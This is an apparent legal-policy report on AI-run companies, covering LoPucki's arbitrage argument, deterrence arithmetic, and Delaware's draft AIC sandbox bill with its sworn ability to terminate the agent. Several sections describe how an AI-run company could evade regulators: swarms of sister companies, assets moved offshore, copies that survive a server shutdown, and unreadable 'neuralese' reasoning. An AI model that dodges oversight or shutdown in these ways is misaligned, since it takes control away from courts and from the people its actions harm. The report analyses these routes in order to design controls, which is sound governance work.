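Of the four methods, the sale of assets is the most dangerous to creditors. It is the phoenix method carried out across a border, and LoPucki notes that it may leave no public record. The other three matter more to regulators, because they let a company escape a new rule about its structure. If Delaware began to require a human manager, Harbor Hosting could convert into an LLC from a state that didn't.

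LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions to find out how many would accept such a company. Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, India and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates let companies both arrive and leave by at least one of these methods. Japan and China allowed neither.

All eight jurisdictions in the same survey required a company to have a member or shareholder from the start. Five also required corporate owners to designate humans to act for them. But LoPucki doubts that this would achieve much, because there is a large market in nominee directors, people who lend their names to a company and follow instructions. Journalists found two individuals who each held more than 4,000 directorships. A program with money could hire such a person and replace anyone who disobeyed.

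LoPucki acknowledges that after a company moves, a government can still seize any assets that remain within its borders and make obedience a condition of doing business there. California, Japan and India also apply some of their own company law to foreign companies based mainly on their territory. LoPucki thinks this would barely affect a company run by software, because the rules concern matters such as shareholder meetings and the election of directors.

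His argument is therefore much stronger for some laws than for others. A company can escape a rule about who must manage it by registering elsewhere, but a law against deceiving customers applies wherever the customers are. Ooki DAO had no home state, but the CFTC still won a judgment against it. If Harbor Hosting became a Cayman company, an Ohio court could still order the seizure of any money it kept in Ohio.

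LoPucki also doubts that states would pass strict rules about structure, because they compete for registration fees. Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked companies run by software. LoPucki replies that founders would register their companies elsewhere, so the state that acted would lose revenue and change very little.

### Finding out who controls a company

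A regulator also has to know which companies software controls. LoPucki argues that American states cannot tell, because they do not collect the information. He tested this with BA 230 Corporation, a Delaware company that had no directors. Delaware law requires a corporation's annual report to name at least one director, but he was able to file the 2016 report online without naming any. In August 2017 the state still listed the company as in good standing.

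#### The Global Shell Games experiment

The best evidence on anonymous companies comes from a field experiment that Jason Sharman and other researchers published in the book *Global Shell Games*. Posing as business consultants, they emailed company-formation firms and asked for a company that could not be traced to them. According to LoPucki, they sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 firms in 181 countries.

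Under international standards, these firms should obtain proof of a customer's identity. Almost half did not ask for a certified or notarized government photo ID, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers also varied the emails at random. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering to pay extra made them less careful. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the United States and Britain.

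In an earlier, smaller test, Sharman wrote to 54 firms in 22 countries. Of the 45 that gave a valid reply, 17 were willing to form a company without independent proof of who he was. He bought two companies, one of them a Nevada corporation whose formation papers did not mention his name. That corporation opened an online account with one of the five largest American banks. He had sent only a scan of a driver's license with an old address.

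These results support LoPucki's claim that a founder is easy to hide. Software can also easily conduct an exchange of emails. But the experiments are more than a decade old, and at least one seller, Meow, now checks more carefully, asking its users for a Social Security number and a selfie. The experiments also tested whether sellers identify the founder, while LoPucki's argument depends on who controls the company after the founder resigns, which even a perfect passport check would not reveal.

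#### Federal ownership reporting

LoPucki considered a federal bill that would have required companies to name their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. He cited an estimate that the bill's predecessor had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress nevertheless enacted a version, the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect at the start of 2021. From January 2024, most small companies had to report anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The reports went to a Treasury bureau and were not public.

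In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from that requirement, leaving only foreign companies that had registered to do business in the country. According to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*, nearly two dozen states have sued over the rollback, calling it an illegal repeal of a law Congress enacted.

LoPucki mispredicted what Congress would do, but the outcome so far is the one he expected. If Harbor Hosting is a Delaware LLC, the March 2025 rule means it does not have to tell the federal government who owns it. A similar Marshall Islands company registered in an American state would still have to report, but would not have to name any American owners.

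Full reporting would not have automatically identified companies run by software. The international definition of a beneficial owner assumes that every chain of ownership ends with a human. A memberless LLC would have had to either admit that it had nobody to name or name someone falsely. LoPucki considers forcing this choice the main value of reporting, because investigators could then question the named person. A study of corruption cases found that hired front men usually confess when the police confront them. A company applying to the IRS for a tax number faces a similar choice, but the IRS does not routinely check the answer.

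### Many companies against one regulator

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, combine mobility and concealment with software's ability to copy itself, which LoPucki mentions only briefly. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp.

In their scenario, as Markovic summarizes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already lets DAOs form companies, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group files court challenges while shifting assets among old and new sister companies. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, a computer security term for one actor operating many fake identities. Here, though, each identity is a real company with the right to sue.

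The legal difficulty is that each company is a separate legal person. A judgment against one does not bind the others unless a court finds a reason to join them, and each can demand notice and a hearing. Companies also have constitutional rights. LoPucki lists protection from unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws, and the right to speak and to spend money on political campaigns. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) raises the same concern and calls this a "massive shortcut", because an AI that runs a company can use rights that companies acquired over several hundred years.

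American law has some tools for dealing with groups of companies. Delaware's attorney general sued six companies linked to Manafort and Gates in one suit. In rare cases, a bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of companies whose affairs are hopelessly entangled, which would stop a group from hiding money in one of its members. Proof that one program ran all the companies would help in both kinds of case. But each tool covers only the companies the regulator has found, which may not include a sister company formed last week.

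A group of that size would also be harder to assemble than the scenario suggests. The IRS issues one tax number a day for each responsible party, so one human would need nearly three years to obtain numbers for 1,000 companies. Ten humans could do it in 100 days, but investigators could then question any of the ten. If the companies were Delaware LLCs, their annual taxes would total $400,000. Companies that dealt only in cryptocurrency might manage without tax numbers or banks, but they could do much less ordinary business.

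Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. Because they argue for one side of the debate and no court has faced a case like this, their scenario is better evidence of where the law is weak than of what is likely to happen.

### Penalties that need a person

Company law has always relied partly on punishing the people who run companies. Chesterman describes corporations as groups of people, whose decisions investigators can ultimately trace to someone. He fears that recognizing AI systems as legal persons would produce "responsibility without retribution".

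*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which mainly discusses Australian law, notes that "you cannot put an AI system in jail." It says the present solution is to trace everything an AI system does back to a legal person, and from there to a human. Under Australian law, a company's officers include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its finances.

The paper's example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. At Harbor Hosting, the same reasoning would make the LLC responsible for the program's actions but, if the LLC had no members, would make no one else responsible.

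Prison is the most obvious missing penalty. If Harbor Hosting has a human owner who told the program to lie, a prosecutor can charge that owner. Some laws also allow charges against people who took no direct part. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. His fine was $250, but the principle gives managers a strong reason to check what their staff do. It can't have that effect in a memberless LLC that has no manager.

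Disqualification fails for the same reason as phoenix laws. A court could ban a program from running companies, but to enforce the ban it would need a way to recognize the program. A copy with a few changed instructions may behave identically but have a different digital fingerprint. Unrelated companies may also use the same commercial AI model, so banning the model would punish thousands of innocent customers.

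Reputation is a more difficult case. A dishonest manager may struggle to find another job or get a loan, whereas a program has no career to protect. But a company's reputation can be valuable whoever runs it. If Harbor Hosting had stored files safely for five years, a replacement company would have to win customers without those reviews. The program therefore has a reason to protect the company's reputation, provided that it is instructed to value future income and that customers can tell an old company from a new one.

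### A deterrence calculation

An example shows how much a personal penalty can add. Suppose a company can gain $1 million by breaking a rule and has a 20 percent chance of being caught. If caught, it pays a $3 million fine but keeps the gain.

The expected fine is 0.20 × $3 million, or $600,000. The expected profit from the violation is therefore $1 million − $600,000, or $400,000, so a company that cared only about money would go ahead. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $1 million ÷ 0.20, or $5 million.

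Now suppose that a human owns and manages the company and would also face prison if caught. The owner would pay $2.5 million to avoid prison, so the expected personal cost is 0.20 × $2.5 million, or $500,000. With the same fine as before, the total expected cost is now $1.1 million. The violation would lose $100,000 on average, so the owner obeys the rule.

| Company | Expected fine paid | Expected personal cost | Expected result |
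|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager who risks prison | $600,000 | $500,000 | Loss of $100,000 |
| Software, with enough money to pay the fine | $600,000 | None | Profit of $400,000 |
| Software, with only $500,000 within reach | $100,000 | None | Profit of $900,000 |

The last row is the most worrying for a regulator. A company that has only $500,000 within a court's reach can lose no more than that, so its expected fine is 0.20 × $500,000, or $100,000, even if the official fine is raised to $50 million. If the regulator caught every violation, the company would lose $500,000 but keep the $1 million it had already moved elsewhere. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies to human-run companies too. Prison matters most in these cases, because an owner can go to jail even when the company has no money.

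But the comparison overstates how strongly the law deters human-run companies. Prosecutors often fine a company without charging any individual. If the manager's chance of prison were only 5 percent, the expected personal cost would fall to $125,000, and the violation would yield an expected profit of $275,000. Many human managers also have employers who pay their legal bills. The difference in deterrence between the two kinds of company depends on how often the law punishes individuals.

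Software might respond to fines more predictably than people do, but only if it is designed to protect the company's money. An executive may break a rule out of panic or overconfidence, whereas a program that compares costs and benefits could react to a higher fine as the regulator intended. A founder who built an agent to preserve a digital archive forever, or to harm a rival, might have given it goals that no fine affects.

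### Proving intent

Many serious offenses, including fraud, require proof of what someone knew or intended. A company has no mind, so American courts attribute to it the knowledge and intent of the people who work for it. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose employees had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers, treating their acts and intentions as the railroad's own. In 1987 a federal appeals court went further in a case about unreported cash withdrawals from the Bank of New England. It allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew, even if no single employee knew everything.

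Neither method works well for Harbor Hosting. It has no employees, and its program is not a legal agent whose intentions the law can attribute to the company. A prosecutor could argue that the operating agreement makes the program's output the company's act, and that the company therefore intends whatever the program's plan was designed to achieve. Bayern's principle only partly supports this argument, because it leaves open what the program meant, a question that a fraud prosecutor has to address.

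A human fraudster seldom leaves written evidence of a motive, but an AI agent may produce a written record of its reasoning before each decision. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre expect such records to run to millions or even billions of documents. They also warn about "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people cannot read. A prosecutor could use another AI system to search a large archive, but a record in neuralese might be useless in court. Even a readable record may not reflect what actually produced the decision.

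Suppose Harbor Hosting's records contain the sentence "Customers will leave if they learn there are no backups." That would be strong evidence of deceit if an employee had written it in an email. In a program's records, it might be one of fifty possibilities the program generated and never used, so a court would have to connect it to the false statement customers received.

The problem of intent affects criminal law most. Customers can sue for breach of contract without proving a motive, and many regulatory violations require only proof of the conduct. A bankruptcy trustee can recover property under a theory of constructive fraud, which doesn't require proof of intent. These claims can cost the company money, but they carry less stigma than a fraud conviction and seldom threaten anyone with prison. Delaware's attorney general has also relied on other people's convictions to cancel companies,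 so if nobody can prove a crime, the company may also avoid dissolution.

### An AI with something to lose

Dissolution ends a company's rights but leaves the program running, and the NRA case shows that judges do not let the state dissolve a company whenever it likes. These limits weaken the argument in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that a company run by AI poses no special problem of control because the state can dissolve any company it creates, a power the paper calls "in effect" an off-switch. The paper is right to distinguish such a company from its main subject, AI systems that might one day have rights like a human being's, which a government could not remove at will.

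The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a different reply. They think that giving AI systems some legal rights could make humans safer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes their proposal as economic rights like those of companies, including the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. In their argument, an AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans gains little by restraint if it owns nothing and expects people to switch it off. Being able to own property and trade would give it an income that depends on continued cooperation and that a court could threaten.

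In the earlier calculation, the software-run company expected a profit of $400,000 from breaking the rule without a personal penalty. To include this reply, suppose that a company caught breaking the rule must also close, and that its future business is worth $5 million. The expected loss of that business is 0.20 × $5 million, or $1 million, which turns the profit into a loss of $600,000. Future business worth more than $2 million would be enough to deter the company. The risk of losing a valuable business can therefore provide some of the deterrence that a manager's fear of prison provides.

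The argument depends on the program being unable to move the business to another company. If it could move 90 percent of the value to a new LLC before the old one closed, it would risk only $500,000, at an expected cost of $100,000, and breaking the rule would again be profitable, by $300,000. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario directly challenges Salib and Goldstein because it describes companies whose assets are always somewhere else. The argument also works poorly for a company like Harbor Hosting, which owes $400,000 more than it has, because a program that expects to lose everything anyway has little reason to be careful with other people's files.

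*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a version that would prevent some of this. Its "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that AI systems run but humans ultimately own. The company gives a changing set of models and copies one stable legal identity, so outsiders know whom they are dealing with and a court can find the owner. The paper relies on incentives and selection instead of deciding which copies count as the same AI. Like the human-owned version of Harbor Hosting, an A-corp leaves a person whom a court can reach, though that person may still have limited liability and no knowledge of what the program did.

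### Dependence on human suppliers

The most practical reply to LoPucki, Hoel and Aguirre is that today's agents still depend on suppliers run by people. A program can copy itself in seconds, but each copy needs a computer. A data center's managers can go to prison or lose their reputations, so some of the personal penalties missing from Harbor Hosting still apply to the people who run its suppliers.

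This also weakens the comparison between copying software and multiplying companies. A thousand new LLCs do not create a thousand times as much computing power. If they all run on servers from the same data center, one supplier can stop them all, however many countries they are registered in. A group that used many suppliers would be harder to stop, but it would have to open and pay for an account with each one.

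Suppliers are an imperfect substitute for a manager, however. They often don't know what a customer's program does, and the law rarely punishes a supplier for a crime it knew nothing about. A rule that punished such suppliers would push them to drop honest customers too.

The dependence may also weaken if software comes to run more of the suppliers. Harbor Hosting already sells storage, and another agent could store a copy of its program there. An investigator who traced that agent to Harbor Hosting would find a second company with no manager to question. But Harbor Hosting rents its servers from a data center that people own, so the investigator would have to go one supplier further to find someone who could switch off the software running both companies.

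## Laws that would require a way to stop the software

Ordinary LLC statutes do not require anyone to be able to switch off the software that runs a company. A draft bill in Delaware would require it, but only for a new kind of company that an AI agent openly manages.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state supervises new businesses closely and can exempt them from some of its rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each AIC would have 24 months to complete its test. A committee would decide who may take part. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, or their delegates.

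### How an AIC differs from an LLC

An AIC's program is its manager and legal agent, so its acts bind the company without a clause like Bayern's, whereas a program in an LLC holds no office and gets its power from the operating agreement. An AIC's public certificate must name the company's owner, describe its business and state that an AI agent manages it. LoPucki complained that American states cannot tell which companies are controlled by software, but anyone could look this up for an AIC.

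The agent must make a signed record of every action it takes. The member must keep the business records of the test, including what the agent received and produced, for at least two years after the test ends.

Intent is hard to prove against a company with no human staff, so the draft would also have courts presume that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen. If Harbor Hosting's program promised customers backups that did not exist, the company would have to show that the false promise was not deliberate. The presumption might fail in a criminal trial, where the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove intent. It would not apply to the member.

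During the trial, an AIC could do its test business only with companies and other entities. Harbor Hosting could store files for a dental practice that is an LLC, but not for a family. Consumers would have no direct contracts with the agent, although the practice's patients could still suffer if the agent lost their records.

### The single member

Every AIC must have exactly one member. The draft's general rules allow a human to be that member, but only entities formed in Delaware can apply to the sandbox, so another company, a partnership or a trust would own every AIC during the sandbox period. The human closest to the AIC would be a "member representative", whom the member chooses to act for it. That person accepts the authority of Delaware's courts but does not take on the AIC's debts.

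A founder could not take Bayern's fourth step with an AIC. A member can transfer its interest only as a whole and only to someone who qualifies, and the transfer takes effect only when the state files a certificate naming the new member. The new member takes on all of the old one's obligations. If the AIC loses its member in some other way, such as the member's bankruptcy, it dissolves at once, with no 90-day period. The operating agreement cannot remove this rule, so the dispute between Bayern and Scherer could not arise.

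Ring ownership is harder to rule out. One AIC cannot own another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can own an AIC, and nothing in the draft requires that LLC to have a human owner. Two LLCs that own each other could therefore own an AIC. The committee would probably notice this in an application, which must name a human contact and disclose the legal history of the applicant's key personnel. It might miss a ring that the member's owners arranged after the AIC was admitted, because the AIC's certificate would still correctly name its member.

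### The capital test

Under section 81-102 of the draft, an AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it meets five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on an uncertain event such as losing a lawsuit.
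5. It holds at least the minimum capital amount in cash or very safe short-term securities.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. A minimum of $10,000 would add little protection for customers, while $1 million would keep out most small businesses.

Cryptocurrency counts toward the fourth condition because it is an asset. It probably does not count toward the fifth, since the draft defines cash as money, currency or an unrestricted balance in a bank account. An AIC could not easily meet that condition with coins that only its program can spend.

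The member must contribute enough cash at the start to pass the test and must add more whenever the AIC would otherwise fail it. If the AIC has assets A, liabilities L and a required minimum M, the fourth condition requires the member to add more than L + M − A. A creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. The AIC can't pay profits to its member if the payment would leave the AIC short of capital.

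Taken literally, this could make an AIC riskier to own than an LLC, whose member can normally let the company fail and lose only the investment. But section 81-303 also provides that a member does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A member would argue that those words limit the duty to add money. Creditors would reply that a duty they can enforce would be pointless if it ended when the company ran short of money. The creditors seem to have the better argument, but the drafters should settle the point, since most of the member's financial risk depends on it.

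The draft's indemnity rule requires an AIC to reimburse its member for most liabilities that arise from lawsuits over that membership, and the exceptions do not mention the duty to add capital. A member who lost a lawsuit and had to add capital could therefore ask for it back. A court would probably refuse, because the customers would otherwise gain nothing.

### Lawsuits against the member

Section 81-303 also limits two arguments that creditors use against the owners of ordinary companies. One is that the company was the owner's "instrumentality", a tool with no real independence, and the other is that it was the owner's legal agent. Neither would be enough by itself if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act.

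A member whose AIC fails the capital test loses this defense but does not automatically become liable for the AIC's acts. Customers would still have to prove their case under ordinary law. Harbor Hosting may have had enough capital to pass the test before it lost its customers' files, in which case its member could use the defense for that loss. Once the company owed $900,000, it would fail the test, and the member would lose the defense for anything the agent did afterwards.

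Even adequate capital does not protect a member that used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law". The draft's definition of "willful" includes someone who should have known that the law prohibited such conduct. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. It remains liable for its own conduct, so customers could still sue it for carelessly releasing an untested program.

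An LLC's owner may give up control of the program to look more separate from the company. The limit on instrumentality claims could also give an AIC's member less reason to do that, because a court could not treat the member's control as enough for liability while the AIC had sufficient capital. The member could keep and use an off-switch without strengthening a case against itself.

### Who could end the company

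Under section 81-601, an AIC dissolves when its operating agreement provides for it, when its member decides to dissolve it, or when it has no member. The Court of Chancery can also dissolve it for cause if a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General applies. Cause includes unlawful activity, too little capital, business outside the stated purpose, and having no AI agent for at least 30 days. The court can order another remedy instead.

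Letting creditors apply is a large change, because customers of an ordinary Delaware LLC cannot ask a court to dissolve it, however much it owes them. The draft also lets the court appoint a receiver to wind up an AIC for cause before the company's cancellation.

Section 8009(e) would let the Secretary of State, as the sandbox's administrator, immediately suspend a member from the trial and order its AIC to dissolve. The Manafort cases, by comparison, took 13 months. The Secretary would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the member has broken the rules or is about to. The grounds include deceptive trade practices, crimes and anything harmful to Delaware's residents. The member could appeal to the committee but not to a court, though it could still try a constitutional challenge.

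As worded, this power applies when the member has done something wrong, even though the agent is supposed to run the company without routine supervision. If the agent deceived customers against its member's instructions, the member could argue that it had done nothing wrong itself. The administrator could reasonably reply that the grounds include activity outside the AIC's authorized purpose, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by naming the AIC and its agent as well as the member.

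### Who could stop the agent

The draft regulates the program mainly through the sandbox application. Section 8005(c)(10)(f) requires the applicant to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the test ends or if the state suspends it earlier. The applicant must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity. The committee must then decide whether the plan for monitoring and ending the test is good enough.

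Ending an AIC does not stop its agent under these rules, and stopping the agent does not end the AIC.

| Event | What happens to the AIC | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The member dissolves the AIC | Winding-up begins, and business can continue for a reasonable time | It may keep running |
| The administrator orders dissolution | Winding-up begins | The member has sworn that it can stop the agent, but no section expressly orders it to |
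| The member terminates the agent | The AIC continues; the member runs it and must name a new agent within 30 days | It stops, if the member's method works |
| The test period ends | The service must close, within 60 days if the member gave proper notice | The member must be able to stop it |

The missing order matters most when the member wants to keep the agent working during winding-up, perhaps because it hopes to sell the business. The draft allows a dissolved AIC to continue trading for as long as is reasonably necessary to get the best value for its assets. The member is in charge of winding-up, but nothing prevents it from leaving the daily work to the agent. The committee could add a rule that a suspension also requires the member to switch off the agent immediately.

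The draft also does not specify how to test the ability to terminate the agent. The administrator has ten business days to review an application, and the committee normally has 30 calendar days from filing to decide. In that time the committee could read a plan but might not find out whether it works. An applicant could honestly swear that it can close the server account without knowing that the agent has copies elsewhere.

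A shutdown drill would be better evidence. The member could switch off the agent while an inspector checked that it had stopped sending payments and that no other copy had taken over. The drill should also show that customers can still retrieve their files and that the member can still spend any cryptocurrency. The draft gives a member the right to see any record the AIC maintains, but that right helps little if the only copy of a private key is encrypted. The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could require a drill and a spare key without any change to the bill.

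The largest gap is that the draft does not amend Delaware's LLC statute. A founder could still form an ordinary LLC whose operating agreement defers to a program, without passing the capital test or swearing to anything. That LLC would owe less than the $1,000 annual tax on an AIC, and it could sell to individuals. The sandbox would therefore attract operators who want official approval or an exemption from some regulation, but a founder who wanted to hide would have no reason to apply. Businesses run by AI already exist without such a law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has hired staff and set prices since April 2026.

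### Harbor Hosting as an AIC

Suppose Harbor Hosting is an AIC whose sole member is an ordinary company, Harbor Parent LLC, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital amount at $100,000. Harbor Hosting's customers are all businesses. As before, it has $300,000 in the bank and $200,000 in cryptocurrency, and it owes $900,000.

To pass the capital test, Harbor Hosting needs assets of more than $1 million ($900,000 + $100,000). It has $500,000, so Harbor Parent must add more than $500,000. The customers can sue to make Harbor Parent pay, and if they succeed, every claim can be paid in full. If nobody can recover the cryptocurrency, Harbor Parent must add more than $700,000.

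How much the customers recover depends on Harbor Parent's own finances. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but the draft doesn't require the member to keep that money afterwards. If Harbor Parent has only $200,000 left, the customers share $700,000 and receive about 77.8 cents per dollar, or 55.6 cents without the cryptocurrency. To get the rest, they would have to pierce Harbor Parent's veil and reach its owners, as with any LLC.

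Stopping the program would be simpler here than if the LLC had no members. When customers complain about the false promises, the Secretary of State can suspend Harbor Parent and order Harbor Hosting to dissolve. Harbor Parent can then tell the data center to shut down the servers and preserve the disks. If Harbor Parent refuses, the Secretary cannot shut down the servers directly, and the state would have to ask a court for an injunction. But the court could order a member to act and summon a named human representative, and Harbor Parent would have difficulty claiming that it cannot stop the agent because it has already sworn that it can.

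If Harbor Parent's method fails, the agent will keep running. The company's false statement might expose it to penalties and would help customers prove carelessness, but the state would still depend on the data center and the other suppliers to stop the agent, as it would without the bill.

### Support and opposition

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a ban on companies run by AI would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They would rather give the agent a legal form, so that people harmed by it have "a defined target" for their claims. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee that worked on the sandbox, similarly told Spotlight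 Delaware that AI agents already carry out transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong.

This argument is strong against memberless LLCs, because an AIC has a public owner, a record of its decisions and some money. It is weaker on what would move offshore. Operators who want to avoid the courts can leave Delaware whether or not the bill passes, and the draft would not stop them.

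The most prominent critic is James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee. On October 26, 2026, he wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan, including safety assessments and records of the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he is concerned owners and investors could escape liability for harm an AI causes, and that he warned the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting the states. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also thinks the liability shield is too generous and that its supporters have not justified it well enough.

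John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, defends the shield as ordinary LLC protection, telling Spotlight Delaware that it keeps owners from being "automatically liable" for the entity's debts. But the draft departs from LLC law by limiting instrumentality claims, which favors the owner, and by imposing a duty to add capital, which may leave the owner paying every debt. Comer and Baker have a strong case against the draft if courts read the duty to add capital narrowly. If courts enforce it as written, customers could be better off than with an LLC, as long as the owner has money.

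Another objection to the draft is its secrecy. Records that the state obtains from applicants and members would not be public, and Quinn notes that this would exempt many of them from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Callahan had said that a sandbox would have "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. Under the draft, the public would see an AIC's certificate and, after the trial, a final report, but normally not the plan for stopping the agent or any record of whether the plan had worked. A business may have good reason to hide its code, but the result of a shutdown drill is much less sensitive, and customers would want to know it.

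The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the case for the plan comes from the official who would run it and the founder of a firm helping to design it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez themselves describe Norm Ai as leading the public-private partnership on the framework. The bill gives Norm Ai no role, but rules requiring companies to monitor agents could create customers for Norm Ai, which sells compliance software.

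The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its other voting members, act as administrator and set the minimum capital amount. Her office would also collect the fees. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees already supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that she said a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit". LoPucki warned about this kind of incentive, which could make a state slow to shut down companies that it has advertised.

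The bill had not been introduced when Quinn wrote on November 19, 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, has said the legislature will not consider it until 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of each house's members because it imposes a tax and fees. Meyer's office said in October that it was reviewing Comer's letter.

### Other designs

In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, lists what the law needs before it can hold anyone accountable for an AI agent: ways to identify the responsible actor, trace causes and attribute authority, and in some cases to ensure that money is available. The Delaware draft provides these through its named member, its records, its rule that the program is a legal agent, and its capital test. All four help a court decide who should pay, but a law could provide all of them and still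 leave nobody able to switch the program off.

#### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Wyoming lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC. Its 2021 statute allowed an algorithm to manage such a DAO only if people could update the underlying smart contracts. This would have excluded an organization built on unchangeable code like that of Tornado Cash's pools. But stopping software takes more than the ability to change its code, and the statute did not require any particular person to have that ability.

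The same 2021 statute dissolved a DAO that took no action and approved no proposals for a year, and let Wyoming's secretary of state dissolve one that no longer had a lawful purpose. The inactivity rule would dissolve abandoned organizations, but not one whose agent kept acting. The secretary's power is closer to Delaware's, although it ends only the company, and the software stays under the control of whoever can update it.

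The Marshall Islands also gives DAOs legal standing. Claimants then have a named company to sue, and that company owns the DAO's property. Legal standing doesn't by itself give anyone control of the computers that run the DAO's software, and those computers may be in another country.

#### Argentina's proposal

In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, it would need no human shareholder, owner or director. The proposal would openly permit what Bayern's method tries to achieve through an LLC's operating agreement. People who trade with such a company could be sure it exists, but they would have no owner to sue. Anyone who wanted to stop the program would have to rely on its suppliers or on a separate power of the state.

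#### The A-corp

The A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own, deals mainly with identity, which its proposers divide into two problems. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them, and the A-corp would provide it through ownership. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI from another as a lasting unit with stable goals, which matters when a law is meant to influence the AI's own behavior.

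Unlike the Delaware sandbox, the A-corp guarantees a human owner. But that owner may have no technical means of stopping the AI, so a legislature that adopted the A-corp should also copy Delaware's sworn statement and add a test.

#### An accountable human and a registry

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an accountable human, and a registry of AI agents. If each agent had a registered identity, a court could recognize a banned agent running a new company, and investigators could list every company an agent ran and act against them all together.

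A registry would depend on honest registration. Operators could register a slightly altered copy under a new identity or leave it unregistered, and those most likely to do harm would have the strongest reason not to register. Banks and data centers could make the registry more effective by refusing unregistered agents. The accountable human would be more useful for stopping a program if the law also required that person to have working access to its servers, since someone who only lends a name could not shut it down, even if fined.

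#### Whether reform can work

LoPucki doubts that rules about a company's structure can work at all, because founders can hire nominees or register in a more permissive state. The Delaware draft partly avoids this objection by offering founders something in return for accepting its rules, but it doesn't address founders who don't want the offer. A requirement that applied to every LLC doing business in a state, wherever it was formed, would reach more of these founders, but the state would first have to find out which LLCs were controlled by software.

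The table shows how far each design would secure the four outcomes.

| Design | The company ends | Someone takes its assets | A person pays | The program stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | Yes, by order of a court or the administrator | Yes, through a receiver, except money behind a lost key | The member, which may be a company with little money | Likely, if the sworn ability is real and the member uses it |
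| Wyoming's 2021 DAO statute | Yes, by order of the secretary of state | Through ordinary creditors' remedies | No new source of payment | Only if someone uses the power to update the code |
| Marshall Islands recognition | Gives the state a registered company to act against | Gives creditors a company to sue | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | Depends on rules Argentina has yet to write | Gives creditors a company to sue | No owner to pay | Not by itself |
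| A-corp | Through its human owners | Through claims against the company | Its owners, within the limits of their liability | Only if the owners have the means |
| Accountable human and agent registry | Easier, because investigators can find related companies | Easier, for the same reason | The accountable human | Only if that human has working access |

Among these designs, only Delaware's draft explicitly requires that someone be able to terminate the agent. A legislature could put the same requirement into its ordinary LLC statute without adopting the rest of the AIC. It could require any LLC that hands its decisions to software to name a human who can shut that software down, to prove with regular drills that the person can do it, and to shut the software down when a court orders it. If the founder had obeyed that law, Harbor Hosting's customers would know whom to name in their request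 for an injunction.
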